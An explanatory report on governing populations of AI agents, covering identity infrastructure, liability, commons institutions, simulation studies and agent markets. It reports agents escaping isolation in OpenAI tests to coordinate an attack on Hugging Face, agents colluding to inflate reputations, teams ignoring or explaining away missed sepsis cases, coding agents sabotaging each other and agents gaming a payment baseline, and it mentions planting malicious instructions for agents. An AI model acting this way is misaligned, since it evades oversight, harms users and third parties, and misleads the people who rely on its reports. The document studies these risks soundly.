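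Chan and colleagues want both agents and people to be able to report incidents, so that harm is detected. This matters most for agents that people run on their own computers, where no company monitors them. The reporting system would need to filter out floods of false reports. Rollbacks would remedy harm by reversing actions such as mistaken payments. They cannot undo a physical injury, and if they were always free, owners would have less reason to supervise their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium or bear part of each loss.

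*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this last kind of infrastructure as less mature. This may seem surprising, because an oversight layer or a rollback helps the first company that installs it, while an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. But companies that would have to reverse transactions may resist rollbacks, which would prevent them from treating a sale as final.

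### What current identifiers and protocols prove

Several parts of this infrastructure were in use by late 2026. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, launched in Australia in January. A cardholder authorises an agent to make purchases, and the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can all see that an agent made them. Visa and Stripe launched similar services.

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the authentication standards body FIDO Alliance, argues that payments also need proof that a particular person authorised a particular agent, within limits the person can change or withdraw. He names Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions towards this. He cites as a precedent OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without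 sharing their password.

Each system proves something fairly narrow:

| System | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth, a signature on an agent's web requests | The request came from the holder of a certain key | Whether the holder is honest or has other keys |
| Decentralised identifiers, which need no central registrar | The same party still controls the name | Who that party is, and whether it has changed the model |
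| Verifiable credentials, signed statements about an agent | A named issuer made the statement | Whether the issuer checked it and whether it is still true |
| Public registries, such as a2aregistry.org | Somebody listed the agent | Whether the listing is accurate and the agent safe |
| Communication protocols, such as Google's A2A | Two agents can exchange messages in a shared format | Whether they mean the same thing by "delivery" |
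| Agent payment services, such as Agent Pay | A cardholder let an agent pay | Whether the purchase was what the cardholder wanted |
| Signed user authorisation | The user approved actions within stated limits | Whether the agent understood the request |

Registries need particular care because agents supply a growing share of their contents. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents, which found that the share of servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry that attaches reputation signals to agents, but these signals come from agents' reports about each other. Agents could collude to inflate the signals, and language models that summarise such reports tend to give praise too much weight.

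The standards for identifiers and credentials are mature, but there is no issuer that most parties trust. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise an equivalent for agents, but they reported in August 2026 that none had taken this on. Meanwhile, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could adopt incompatible standards in their agent frameworks.

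Withdrawing a credential is harder than issuing one, because no central provider is in touch with everyone who might check it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. This works poorly for long-running agents, which repeatedly need new ones.

### Who pays for the harm

Many proposals make a human or an organisation responsible for each agent. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent is not a legal entity. It has no property that a court could award to a victim. The operator does have property, and can also choose the model, limit the agent's permissions and buy insurance. Making the operator responsible also avoids the copying problem, since 17 copies still have one operator. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, similarly regard agents as intermediaries, like brokers or estate agents, and not simply as internet users. Such intermediaries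 may know too little or serve their client badly.

If an office agent causes a loss, the employee who used it, the manager who reviewed its actions and the company might share responsibility. The developer's share is less settled. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially concerning model developers. Some harms have no obvious culprit, such as when thousands of agents each make a reasonable decision and together disrupt a market.

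Liability insurance could give operators a reason to make their agents more reliable before anything goes wrong. An insurer that knew how often overseers had to stop an agent's actions could charge more to cover unreliable agents. Oversight layers could supply this information, but operators would then have a reason to stop fewer actions or leave some stops unrecorded.

Arbel and colleagues accept operator liability but think it will often fail. The operator may be dead, insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Even a careful operator may be unable to predict what an agent will do, and watching every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. They compare holding only operators liable to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murders but not the employee.

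Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. The law would recognise only actions that carry the A-corp's digital certificate, so each recognised action would trace back to a human owner. The agents in charge would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to avoid fines and to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to lose their resources and disappear, leaving companies that act like single, coherent agents.

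This depends on the agents valuing future resources more than what they could gain from one large fraud. The renaming problem also applies to companies. If an owner can cheaply set up a new A-corp after the old one runs out of money, victims recover little and the owner starts afresh. A minimum capital requirement would work like the fee for a new name, and would burden small, honest entrants in the same way. Legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make both the agents and their owners easier to hold to account.

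### Who can act

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* presented the results of a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It sets out five areas for action:

- Identify: develop standard agent IDs and model registries.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude or give in to manipulation.
- Monitor: watch continuously for emerging risks, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
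- Report: create ways to report incidents before they spread.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and procurement standards to reward responsible behaviour.

A government could buy only agents with a verifiable operator, even before it passes a liability law. Most of the other measures require somebody to build and run a shared system, and in open environments it is often unclear who would do so. Reid and colleagues address this by sorting the possible controls according to who could put them in place.

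A company that deploys an agent can restrict it to a narrow task and a short list of tools. An agent that only answers questions about a shop's catalogue can do little damage, whoever it talks to. If the company wants a more general agent, it can set rules for which strangers the agent may deal with and how much it may risk on them. It can also limit how much the agent spends and how fast it acts, and treat all output from outside tools as untrusted. The company can give its agents credentials under voluntary standards, although only counterparties that support the same standards will benefit.

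Other controls need public infrastructure. Someone has to run the services that verify credentials, link agents to their principals and detect clusters of fake identities. Tool registries have to let agents check who published a tool, and the registries have to remove tools that turn out to be malicious.

Some controls are not currently possible. No authority can make every agent carry an ID. A commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents but has no incentive to do so for agents that people host themselves. Reid and colleagues found no deployed reputation system that both resists Sybil attacks and encourages negative reports. No single operator can stop a failure that is spreading across several platforms, and an operator that tried might be liable for the interruption.

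A company therefore cannot make an open environment safe by adopting good identity standards, but it can limit its own losses or decline to send its agents there.

### Privacy, surveillance and gatekeeping

If every agent's actions could be traced to a named person, the logs would show what that person reads, buys and asks about. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Attackers could also use leaked logs to find valuable targets and learn which websites a victim's agent visits, then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

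Identity binding can keep names private. A credential could reveal only that some real person is responsible. A trusted intermediary could also hold the names and disclose them only under set conditions, much as internet providers can share customer details in a criminal investigation. But the intermediary becomes a target for hackers and for governments that want more access than the rules allow.

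Whoever issues identities can decide who takes part. A dominant platform could refuse credentials to rivals' agents or charge high fees, and requiring state documents would shut out people who have none. Friedman and Resnick's pseudonyms need a single issuer for each marketplace, because competing issuers could not enforce the limit of one per person without sharing their records. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the role, with a fixed price and regular audits.

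A pseudonym that covers every online marketplace gives its holder more to lose by cheating than one that covers a single site, but it also connects activities that people want to keep apart. Friedman and Resnick mention a seller who would not want to sell sex toys and children's toys under the same name.

How much identification is justified depends on its purpose. A reputation requires only a lasting name, so an untraceable pseudonym is enough. A lawsuit requires a link to someone who can pay, which such a pseudonym rules out. A deposit can partly replace that link, because a marketplace can use it to compensate a victim without knowing who the cheater is. But the deposit covers losses only up to its value, and like the fee for a new name, it keeps out people who cannot afford it. An agent that reads public web pages needs almost none of this, while one that signs large contracts with strangers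 should have an operator a court can find.

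## Norms and institutions for agent populations

A marketplace that can identify a cheating agent still needs a way to decide what counts as cheating, who checks for it and what happens to the cheater. People settle these questions partly through habits that nobody designed and partly through written rules. Researchers are now testing both on populations of AI agents.

### Conventions, norms, rules and institutions

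Five fishing boats share a lake, each run by an agent for a different owner. If all the boats circle the lake clockwise to avoid collisions, they have a convention. Each boat does best to follow it as long as the others do.

A norm is a shared standard upheld by the reactions of others. For example, fishing boats have a norm if each takes at most 10 tons of fish a season and the others stop sharing weather reports with any boat that takes more. The limit needs those reactions because a boat can gain by ignoring it.

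A rule states explicitly what somebody may, must or must not do, such as a written catch limit of 10 tons with a fixed penalty. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that determines who sets the limit, who weighs the catch, who hears complaints and who can change any of this.

Much of the work on institutions for agents builds on that of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She sorted an institution's rules into three levels. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis adopt these levels for software in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*. Operational rules govern daily use, such as the catch limit in a fishery. Collective-choice rules govern how members change the operational rules, for example by majority vote. Constitutional rules determine who may write the collective-choice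 rules. The lower levels are easier to change, so fishers can adjust the catch limit every season without arguing again about who has a vote.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes two views of institutions that the economist Masahiko Aoki tried to reconcile. In the first, an institution is the rules of a game. In the second, it is an equilibrium that the players reach, so a written catch limit that every fishing boat ignores is not an institution.

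Agents can also develop practices that defeat the rules. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, by Petter Törnberg, gives the example of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They developed their own conventions and division of labour, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

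### How one over-user empties a lake

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of and shrinks with each use. AI agents already share such resources, including computing power and codebases (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*). Copying a dataset does not use it up, but the servers that host it and the labour that maintains it can run short (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*).

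In 1968, the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described open access, where anyone may take as much as they like. Many real commons have members and rules, and some have lasted for centuries.

The standard commons for testing AI agents is the lake that Huang and colleagues used in their fishing game. It comes from GovSim, a simulation by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*. If the agents together catch *H* tons from a stock of *S*, the next stock is

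min(100, 2(*S* − *H*)).

The sustainable catch from a full lake is 10 tons for each of the five agents. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others continue to take 10:

| Season | Stock at the start | Total catch | Fish left to breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In the third season, the agents want 60 tons but only 40 are left. If they divide the 40 tons in proportion to what each wants, the over-user ends up with about 53 tons over the three seasons and each of the others with about 27. With restraint, each could have caught 120 tons over twelve seasons.

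An agent gains from over-use if the others catch less to compensate. If they cut their catch to 7.5 tons each, the total stays at 50 tons and the over-user can take 20 tons every season. Over-use also benefits the agent in a known final season, when nobody needs the remaining fish.

Even a small mistake can empty the lake. If the agents catch 51 tons once and then return to 10 tons each, the stock falls to 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and they empty the lake in the seventh season. The shortfall doubles every season, so a fixed limit of 10 tons each is safe only while the lake is full. A limit of half the current stock prevents this decline, but somebody has to measure the stock as well as the catches.

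Suppose a monitor notices the over-user after the first season, when the stock is 80 tons. The lake refills if the agents catch only 30 tons in the second season. If the over-user is barred from fishing that season, the others get 7.5 tons each. Over the two seasons, the over-user has caught 20 tons, the same as if it had obeyed the limit, and the others have caught 17.5 tons each.

A one-season ban therefore cancels the gain only if detection is certain. If the monitor catches an over-user with probability *p* and the ban lasts *k* seasons, the agent gains 10 tons and expects to lose 10*pk* tons. Over-use has no expected net gain when *pk* is at least 1. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the ban would have to last at least ten seasons.

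Graduated sanctions start low and rise with each offence, so an agent that breaks a rule by mistake, perhaps because its scales were faulty, receives only a light penalty, while a persistent over-user eventually loses its place. However, a mild first penalty may not deter an agent that plans to cheat only once.

Grim trigger would be a poor choice here. The other agents would punish one offence by fishing without limit, which would destroy the stock they depend on. Ostrom's team found no community that used it.

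### Ostrom's eight principles as software

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful commons had in common, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She then identified eight more general features of the institutions that lasted. Garrido-Merchán restates them for AI resources such as data and computing power. For a population of software agents, they might mean the following:

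| Principle | What it requires | For software agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | A list of admitted agents and their operators, with access keys that expire |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Limits suit the state of the resource, and users contribute to its upkeep | A quota that follows the current load on a server, and a fee for using it |
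| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Votes on the quota by agents or their principals |
| 4. Monitoring | Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | Usage logs that members can check |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious and how frequent the breaches are | A warning, then slower access, suspension and exclusion |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | An appeal that can correct a faulty log |
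| 7. A right to organise | Outside authorities let users make their own rules | A platform that respects the group's decisions |
| 8. Nested layers | Larger systems contain smaller ones with their own rules | Rules for one server within wider rules for a data centre |

Pitt and colleagues wrote the first six principles in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. These rules include procedures that let members change them, unlike the fixed scripts of an electronic institution.

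The formal version separates what an agent can physically do from what the institution empowers it to do. An agent allotted 50 units of water may be physically able to pump 60. But it cannot cast a valid vote unless it is a member, the ballot is open and it has not yet voted, because the rules determine what counts as a vote.

If the agent pumps 60 units, a monitor, who must also be a member, can report it. The report raises the agent's offence count from 0 to 1, and an agent in the role of head can then impose a first-level sanction. The agent's requests for water have no effect until the head lifts the sanction. After a second offence, the institution may exclude the agent. If the agent appeals successfully, its sanction level and offence count each fall by one. In this simple version, the head imposes sanctions and decides appeals, so a biased head could do a lot of damage.

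To test the principles, Pitt and colleagues simulated 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool of up to 10,000 units that refilled at a changing rate. At first all members obeyed the rules, but half the outsiders stole. With frequent checks on outsiders and no other principle, every institution ran out of resources after about 140 steps. Adding allocation rules made a fifth of them last more than twice as long. When members could also vote on the allocation method, all the institutions lasted to the end.

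The members voted at every step, while the outside authority they replaced reviewed the method only every 50 steps. Both used the same decision procedure, so the advantage may have come from speed rather than participation, which would weaken the support for collective choice.

The researchers then let half the members take up to 20% more than their allocation and added some honest mistakes. With only the first three principles, four fifths of the institutions collapsed within 140 steps. Monitoring, sanctions and appeals were meant to deal with this. Checking one member used 50 units, as much as an average member requested in one step. Checking a tenth of the members at each step therefore used the equivalent of about a ninth of all members' requests.

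Checking members less often would save resources but weaken deterrence. The first ban lasted five steps, so if a tenth of the members were checked at each step, an over-user could expect to lose half a step's allocation per offence, more than the fifth of an allocation it gained. If one in a hundred were checked, the expected loss would be only a twentieth.

Pitt and colleagues' simulation is too limited to support their conclusion that Ostrom's principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions. It left out the eighth principle and met the seventh only because it contained no outside authority. Its monitors never made mistakes, and the researchers programmed its agents so that they could reform after a sanction.

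### GovSim

GovSim replaced programmed agents with language models. Piatti and colleagues had five copies of the same model fish a shared lake for up to twelve simulated months. Each month, the agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had caught, and then talked. The fish stock collapsed if it fell below 5 tons. Two other versions of the game used the same mathematics but with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

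Most of the 15 models tested in 2024 failed in every run, and several used up the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, lasting all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Many models could not work out how their catch would affect the group later, which seems to have been a large part of the problem. Communication reduced over-use by 21%.

A prompt asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the prompt, which includes the largest sustainable catch. The improvement could therefore have come from the moral argument or from giving agents a number they would otherwise have had to calculate.

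In a test of how robust agents' norms were, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing a fishery before a selfish newcomer arrived. The number of runs that lasted twelve months fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, which could be chance. The drop in the average catch, from 66 to 35 units per agent, is less likely to be chance. In one run, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less. The group's only other way to enforce its norm was to fish more itself.

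### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents on the lake make laws. After each month's fishing, they discussed possible laws and could propose one as a short Python program. A law could cap catches, impose fines, move fish between members' accounts and a common treasury, or expel a member. Before each vote, the software ran the proposal on a copy of the lake and showed voters the effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically every month from then on.

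Each agent needed 7 tons a month. An agent that caught less drew on its savings and left the game permanently when they ran out. Rehm varied how much the lake could support. In the first version, a full lake yielded 50 tons a month, well above the 35 that five agents needed. In the second, the yield gradually fell to 32.5, so the agents had to save some of the early surplus. In the third, it fell to 28, enough for only four agents.

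Eight models from four companies each played every version five times. The table shows how often the group lasted twelve months without anyone starving:

| | Plenty for five | Enough if they save | Enough for only four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power to make laws | 52.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Power to make laws | 75% | 5% | 2.5% |

Expelled members do not count as starving, so a group that expelled someone could still count as a success. The gain under abundance is promising but uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for making six comparisons.

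Under scarcity, most proposed laws failed in the vote. Across the three versions, the agents passed 531 of the 2,171 laws they proposed. Laws that would immediately expel a named member made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

In the third version, voters had good reason, beyond any squeamishness, to reject many of the expulsion bills. Expelling one member in time would have matched demand to the yield of a full lake, but 91 of the 118 bills that named someone to expel would have removed two or more. However, a group that had already overfished might have needed to expel more than one member.

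Rehm also repeatedly put one expulsion law from a game to a vote, varying only the timing of the expulsion. When the expulsion would happen at once, the preview named the victim and 8% of votes were in favour. When it would happen only in a future crisis, the preview showed no victim and 55% were in favour. Most voters still understood the law. Two thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their own explanations. When a note named the future victim, support fell to 33%.

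A designer who lets agents vote on laws written as code should make the preview show what a law could do later as well as what it does now. If the preview showed only immediate effects, an author could improve a harmful law's chance of passing by delaying the harm.

Two other changes helped in the third version. Starting with 100 tons in the common treasury raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and in 10 of the 11 successful runs all five members stayed. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting achieved the same rate, but members were removed in every successful run. Despite the equal success rates, the outcomes were therefore very different for the agents, and in a real system they would be for the agents' users too.

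The rate rose to 15% when one agent could pass laws alone, but the increase could be due to chance. Single rulers also passed fewer laws than majorities did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of concentrated power.

### Törnberg's seven principles and MoltJournal

A lake mainly needs restraint, but a group that produces knowledge also needs to find its own errors. Törnberg combines Ostrom's work with social epistemology, the study of how groups reach reliable beliefs, to propose seven principles for AI institutions. He applies them to science done by AI agents:

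| Principle | Application in science | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn credits for reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own | Superficial reviews, collusion and barriers to newcomers |
| 2. Accountable authority that others can contest | Editors earn their roles through good decisions, and authors can appeal | Conformity, biased appeals and entrenched editors |
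| 3. Separate functions | Reviewers check whether a finding is sound, and a separate process decides how much attention it deserves | Weaker coordination |
| 4. Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and give their views before seeing others' | Apparent diversity that hides shared errors |
| 5. Criticism and correction | Replications and challenges earn rewards after publication | Noise and strategic challenges |
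| 6. Human direction with autonomy for agents | People set the research goals and agents choose the methods | Neglect of unexpected discoveries and of progress that is hard to measure |
| 7. Learning and adaptation | Researchers compare rules and revise them | Rules that work separately but fail together |

The reviewing credits address an imbalance, since an agent can write papers far faster than anyone can check them and has no professional duty to review. But if the journal awards credits by the number of reviews, agents can produce worthless reviews just as fast. Törnberg therefore suggests reviewing the reviews, which recreates the original problem on a smaller scale.

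He proposes testing whether principles drawn from human institutions work for agents by comparing matched populations, in which the same models have the same tasks and resources but follow different rules. For example, one population could review papers voluntarily while an identical one had to earn the right to publish. Researchers could give both some papers with known errors and count how many the reviewers found.

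These experiments would measure what a population achieves separately from whether it stays within the goals and limits humans set, because a rule might improve results while making the population less likely to stay within them. The experiments could not determine whether the goals themselves were legitimate, which remains a question for human authority.

Törnberg built MoltJournal, a scientific journal that AI agents use through an API, to show how such an institution could work. It implements the first five principles. Its rules are public, machine-readable and versioned, and a public log records every decision. Operators are responsible for their agents, and the journal records which model produced each contribution. Törnberg describes the design but reports no results from it.

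Rehm's experiment comes close to a matched test, since the same models played with and without the power to make laws. But in one test, agents on the overcrowded lake voted on a law that would expel them, and their votes depended on the prompt. After a sentence about duty to the community, 91% of votes were in favour, compared with 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest. A matched experiment that uses only one set of prompts may therefore measure the effect of the wording as much as the effect of the institution.

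### Diffusion of responsibility in teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents to single agents running the same model. In each team, a project manager divided a programming job among eight coders. All the agents had the same goal, so any loss of safety had to come from how they worked together.

One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

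Single agents gave more weight to safety than teams did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by one agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second job, the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore cannot predict how safe a team will be from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another job.

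Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Team members often tested only their own part of the software and never ran the whole system on patient data. When they noticed that the software missed sepsis cases, they were more likely than a single agent to ignore this, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

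Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, found the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. The evidence that these behaviours explain the gap is weaker in the recommender job, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to make one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file, and to write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. On the sepsis job, the lead alone raised the average score by 26 points, the specification alone by 15, and both together by 32.

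The lead and the document seem to work differently. The lead made testing and repairs more likely. The document hardly changed how often agents looked for problems, but probably made each coder more cautious about its own part.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close it either, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

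The results partly replicated in a different kind of work. When teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical requests, an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics score above a single agent's. Adding a safety document raised it further.

All the models came from Anthropic, and each team worked for one owner. An owner can give one agent authority over every file, but no one in an open system can give a safety lead the right to rewrite another company's agent. The nearest equivalent would be a monitor with the power to pause a shared service, and the participants or the service's operator would have to agree to that.

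### Where the human analogy fails

Members of a fishing village have fixed identities, usually stay for years, and need time and effort to meet. Agents can differ in all these respects, and the differences affect some principles more than others.

Clear boundaries, collective choice and graduated sanctions depend on fixed identities, but an owner can register one agent and run many copies behind the same access key. If every agent has a vote, whoever runs the most agents can control the rules. Graduated sanctions are especially vulnerable, because an offender that returns under a new name always gets the mild penalty for a first offence. Törnberg therefore makes operators accountable. His reviewing credits also need accountable operators, because agents could otherwise escape their obligations by changing names.

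Villagers who overfish have to live with an empty lake, but an agent may finish its task and never return. A ban affects such an agent only if its instructions or training make it care, or if its principal loses money or access. Monitoring and voting by users have the same weakness, since both assume that the users will live with the results. The large effect of one sentence in Rehm's experiment suggests that an agent's concern for its own future in the group can depend heavily on the prompt. A designer can restore some of the stake in the outcome by requiring a deposit from the principal or by letting principals vote instead of their agents.

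Several of Ostrom's principles are easier to apply when communication takes little time or effort. Agents can vote every minute, and software can log every use of a shared server. But agents can also appeal every sanction, so a free conflict-resolution system may need to charge a small fee or limit appeals. Frequent communication can also spread one agent's mistake to the rest, which makes it harder to follow Törnberg's principles of independence and criticism. If ten copies of a model agree, they provide little more evidence than one copy, particularly if they have read each other's answers. Frequent communication also makes it easier for agents to form secret agreements.

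The success of rules that fit local conditions depends least on what the agents are like. For example, limiting the catch to half the current fish stock protects the lake whether villagers or software companies own the boats, as long as someone enforces the limit. Separating those who do the work from those who judge it is similarly robust, though less so if both run the same model.

The right to organise and nested layers of governance depend on authorities outside the group. For example, the users of a shared API could have their agents agree on a quota and a scale of penalties, but the agreement would bind a newcomer only if the API's operator refused service to agents that broke it.

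## Markets in which agents trade for people

The users of a shared API could trade access to it, as in Miller and Drexler's agoric systems, instead of agreeing on a quota. Agents now also buy and sell ordinary goods for people, and the design of these markets affects who gains from them.

### The sandbox economy

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody designed it for a purpose, and emergent if it grew up as people adopted agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the economy and events in the human economy outside it affect each other.

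| | Permeable | Impermeable, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Personal agents buy from websites with their users' cards | Agents on one company's servers start trading favours that nobody outside can use (an imagined case) |
| Intentional | Project Deal, in which agents traded office workers' real belongings | Economy of Minds, in which agents bid play money for the chance to work on a problem |

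*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes the last example, a Harvard project with 10 to 17 agents. Agents whose actions help solve the problem earn play money, while unhelpful ones lose it and may have to leave. Nobody outside the project would lose savings if this money became worthless. A group built on Llama 3.1 raised its accuracy on maths problems from 15.9% to 57% with practice. A single agent using the same model scored 51.9%.

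Tomašev and colleagues expect the opposite kind of economy, emergent and highly permeable, unless people act to prevent it. Permeability makes an agent market useful, since an agent can get its user a hotel room only if it can spend real money and its deals bind a real hotel. But losses spread through the same connections. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Tomašev and colleagues think bargaining between personal agents could become similarly fast, and that a crash could then spread before anyone had time to react.

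One proposal is to give agents a separate currency and restrict its exchange for ordinary money. If users could convert at most $50 a month, a collapse of the currency would cost them only the credits they held. But their agents could not buy a $400 flight with a month's credits. No company can set such a limit for the whole agent economy, because others can still connect their agents to real bank accounts.

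### An auction with equal budgets

Existing protocols let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), none yet determines who gets the resource when many agents want it. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of currency. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division passes his "envy test" for fairness if nobody would prefer another person's goods and leftover money to their own.

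Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a computer that is free for 8 hours in the daytime and 14 at night. Each user's agent has 100 credits, which are worthless after the auction. Ana needs quick answers, so a daytime hour is worth four night hours to her. To Chloe it is worth two, and Ben doesn't mind when his jobs run. A program announces a price for each kind of hour and adjusts it until the agents ask for exactly the hours available. This happens at 20 credits for a daytime hour and 10 for a night hour:

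| | Hours bought | Value to the user, in night hours | Value to the user of the best other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 daytime | 20 | 16 |
| Ben | 10 night | 10 | 7 |
| Chloe | 3 daytime, 4 night | 10 | 10 |

The result had to pass the envy test because all three agents had the same budget and faced the same prices, so each could have bought either of the other two bundles.

Now suppose Ben needs one daytime hour before a deadline and would give up to 6 night hours for it. Chloe would accept anything above 2. Two equally skilled agents might settle on 4, so each user gains the equivalent of 2 night hours. If Chloe's agent is the better negotiator, it might hold out for 5, so she gains 3 and Ben gains 1. Both still benefit, but their bargaining power is unequal even though their budgets were equal.

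An agent's skill at using what it buys matters too. If Ana's agent completes twice as much work per hour as the others, her 5 hours are worth 10 of theirs. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively and use resources more efficiently. A designer can limit the bargaining advantage by having agents trade at common prices instead of haggling in pairs, but common prices don't reduce the difference in efficiency.

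The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want to use one. And it requires each agent to know what its user wants. If Ana's agent wrongly assumed she didn't mind when her jobs ran, it would buy night hours and she would miss her deadlines.

### Mission economies and infrastructure

A mission economy pays agents for progress towards a public goal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest trying this on a small scale first, for example on a university campus's energy grid. The university might give credits to agents that move their buildings' electricity use away from the evening peak, and let them spend the credits on computing time.

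If the payment rule rewarded reductions from a building's usual consumption, an agent could waste electricity for a week to raise that level, then collect credits for stopping. Tomašev and colleagues also review criticisms of mission-oriented policy among humans. Its planners may define the goal too simply, consult too few groups, favour particular companies or technologies, rely too heavily on top-down control, and overlook side effects.

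They suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people because they are more predictable and have simpler motives. The coding agents that sabotaged each other in Anthropic's tests are evidence against this. Even perfect coordination would not fix a badly chosen goal.

Both proposals need supporting infrastructure. Equal budgets are open to Sybil attacks, since Ben could register twice and bid with 200 credits. Possible defences include iris scans and vouching by people the system has already verified. Bargaining agents also need privacy. A buyer's agent can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that it has enough money without disclosing its whole budget.

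Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity in the market. A second automated system could freeze accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide only the most difficult or serious cases. All three tiers would rely on records that agents cannot alter.

### Search and speed in Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could find good deals in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistants acted for customers, and other agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The market came in two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing.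 The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid.

When the search tool gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Results were worse with an ordinary text search, where assistants wrote their own queries. The leading models still did better than always choosing the cheapest business with the right menu, because they asked about requirements the menu did not mention, such as parking.

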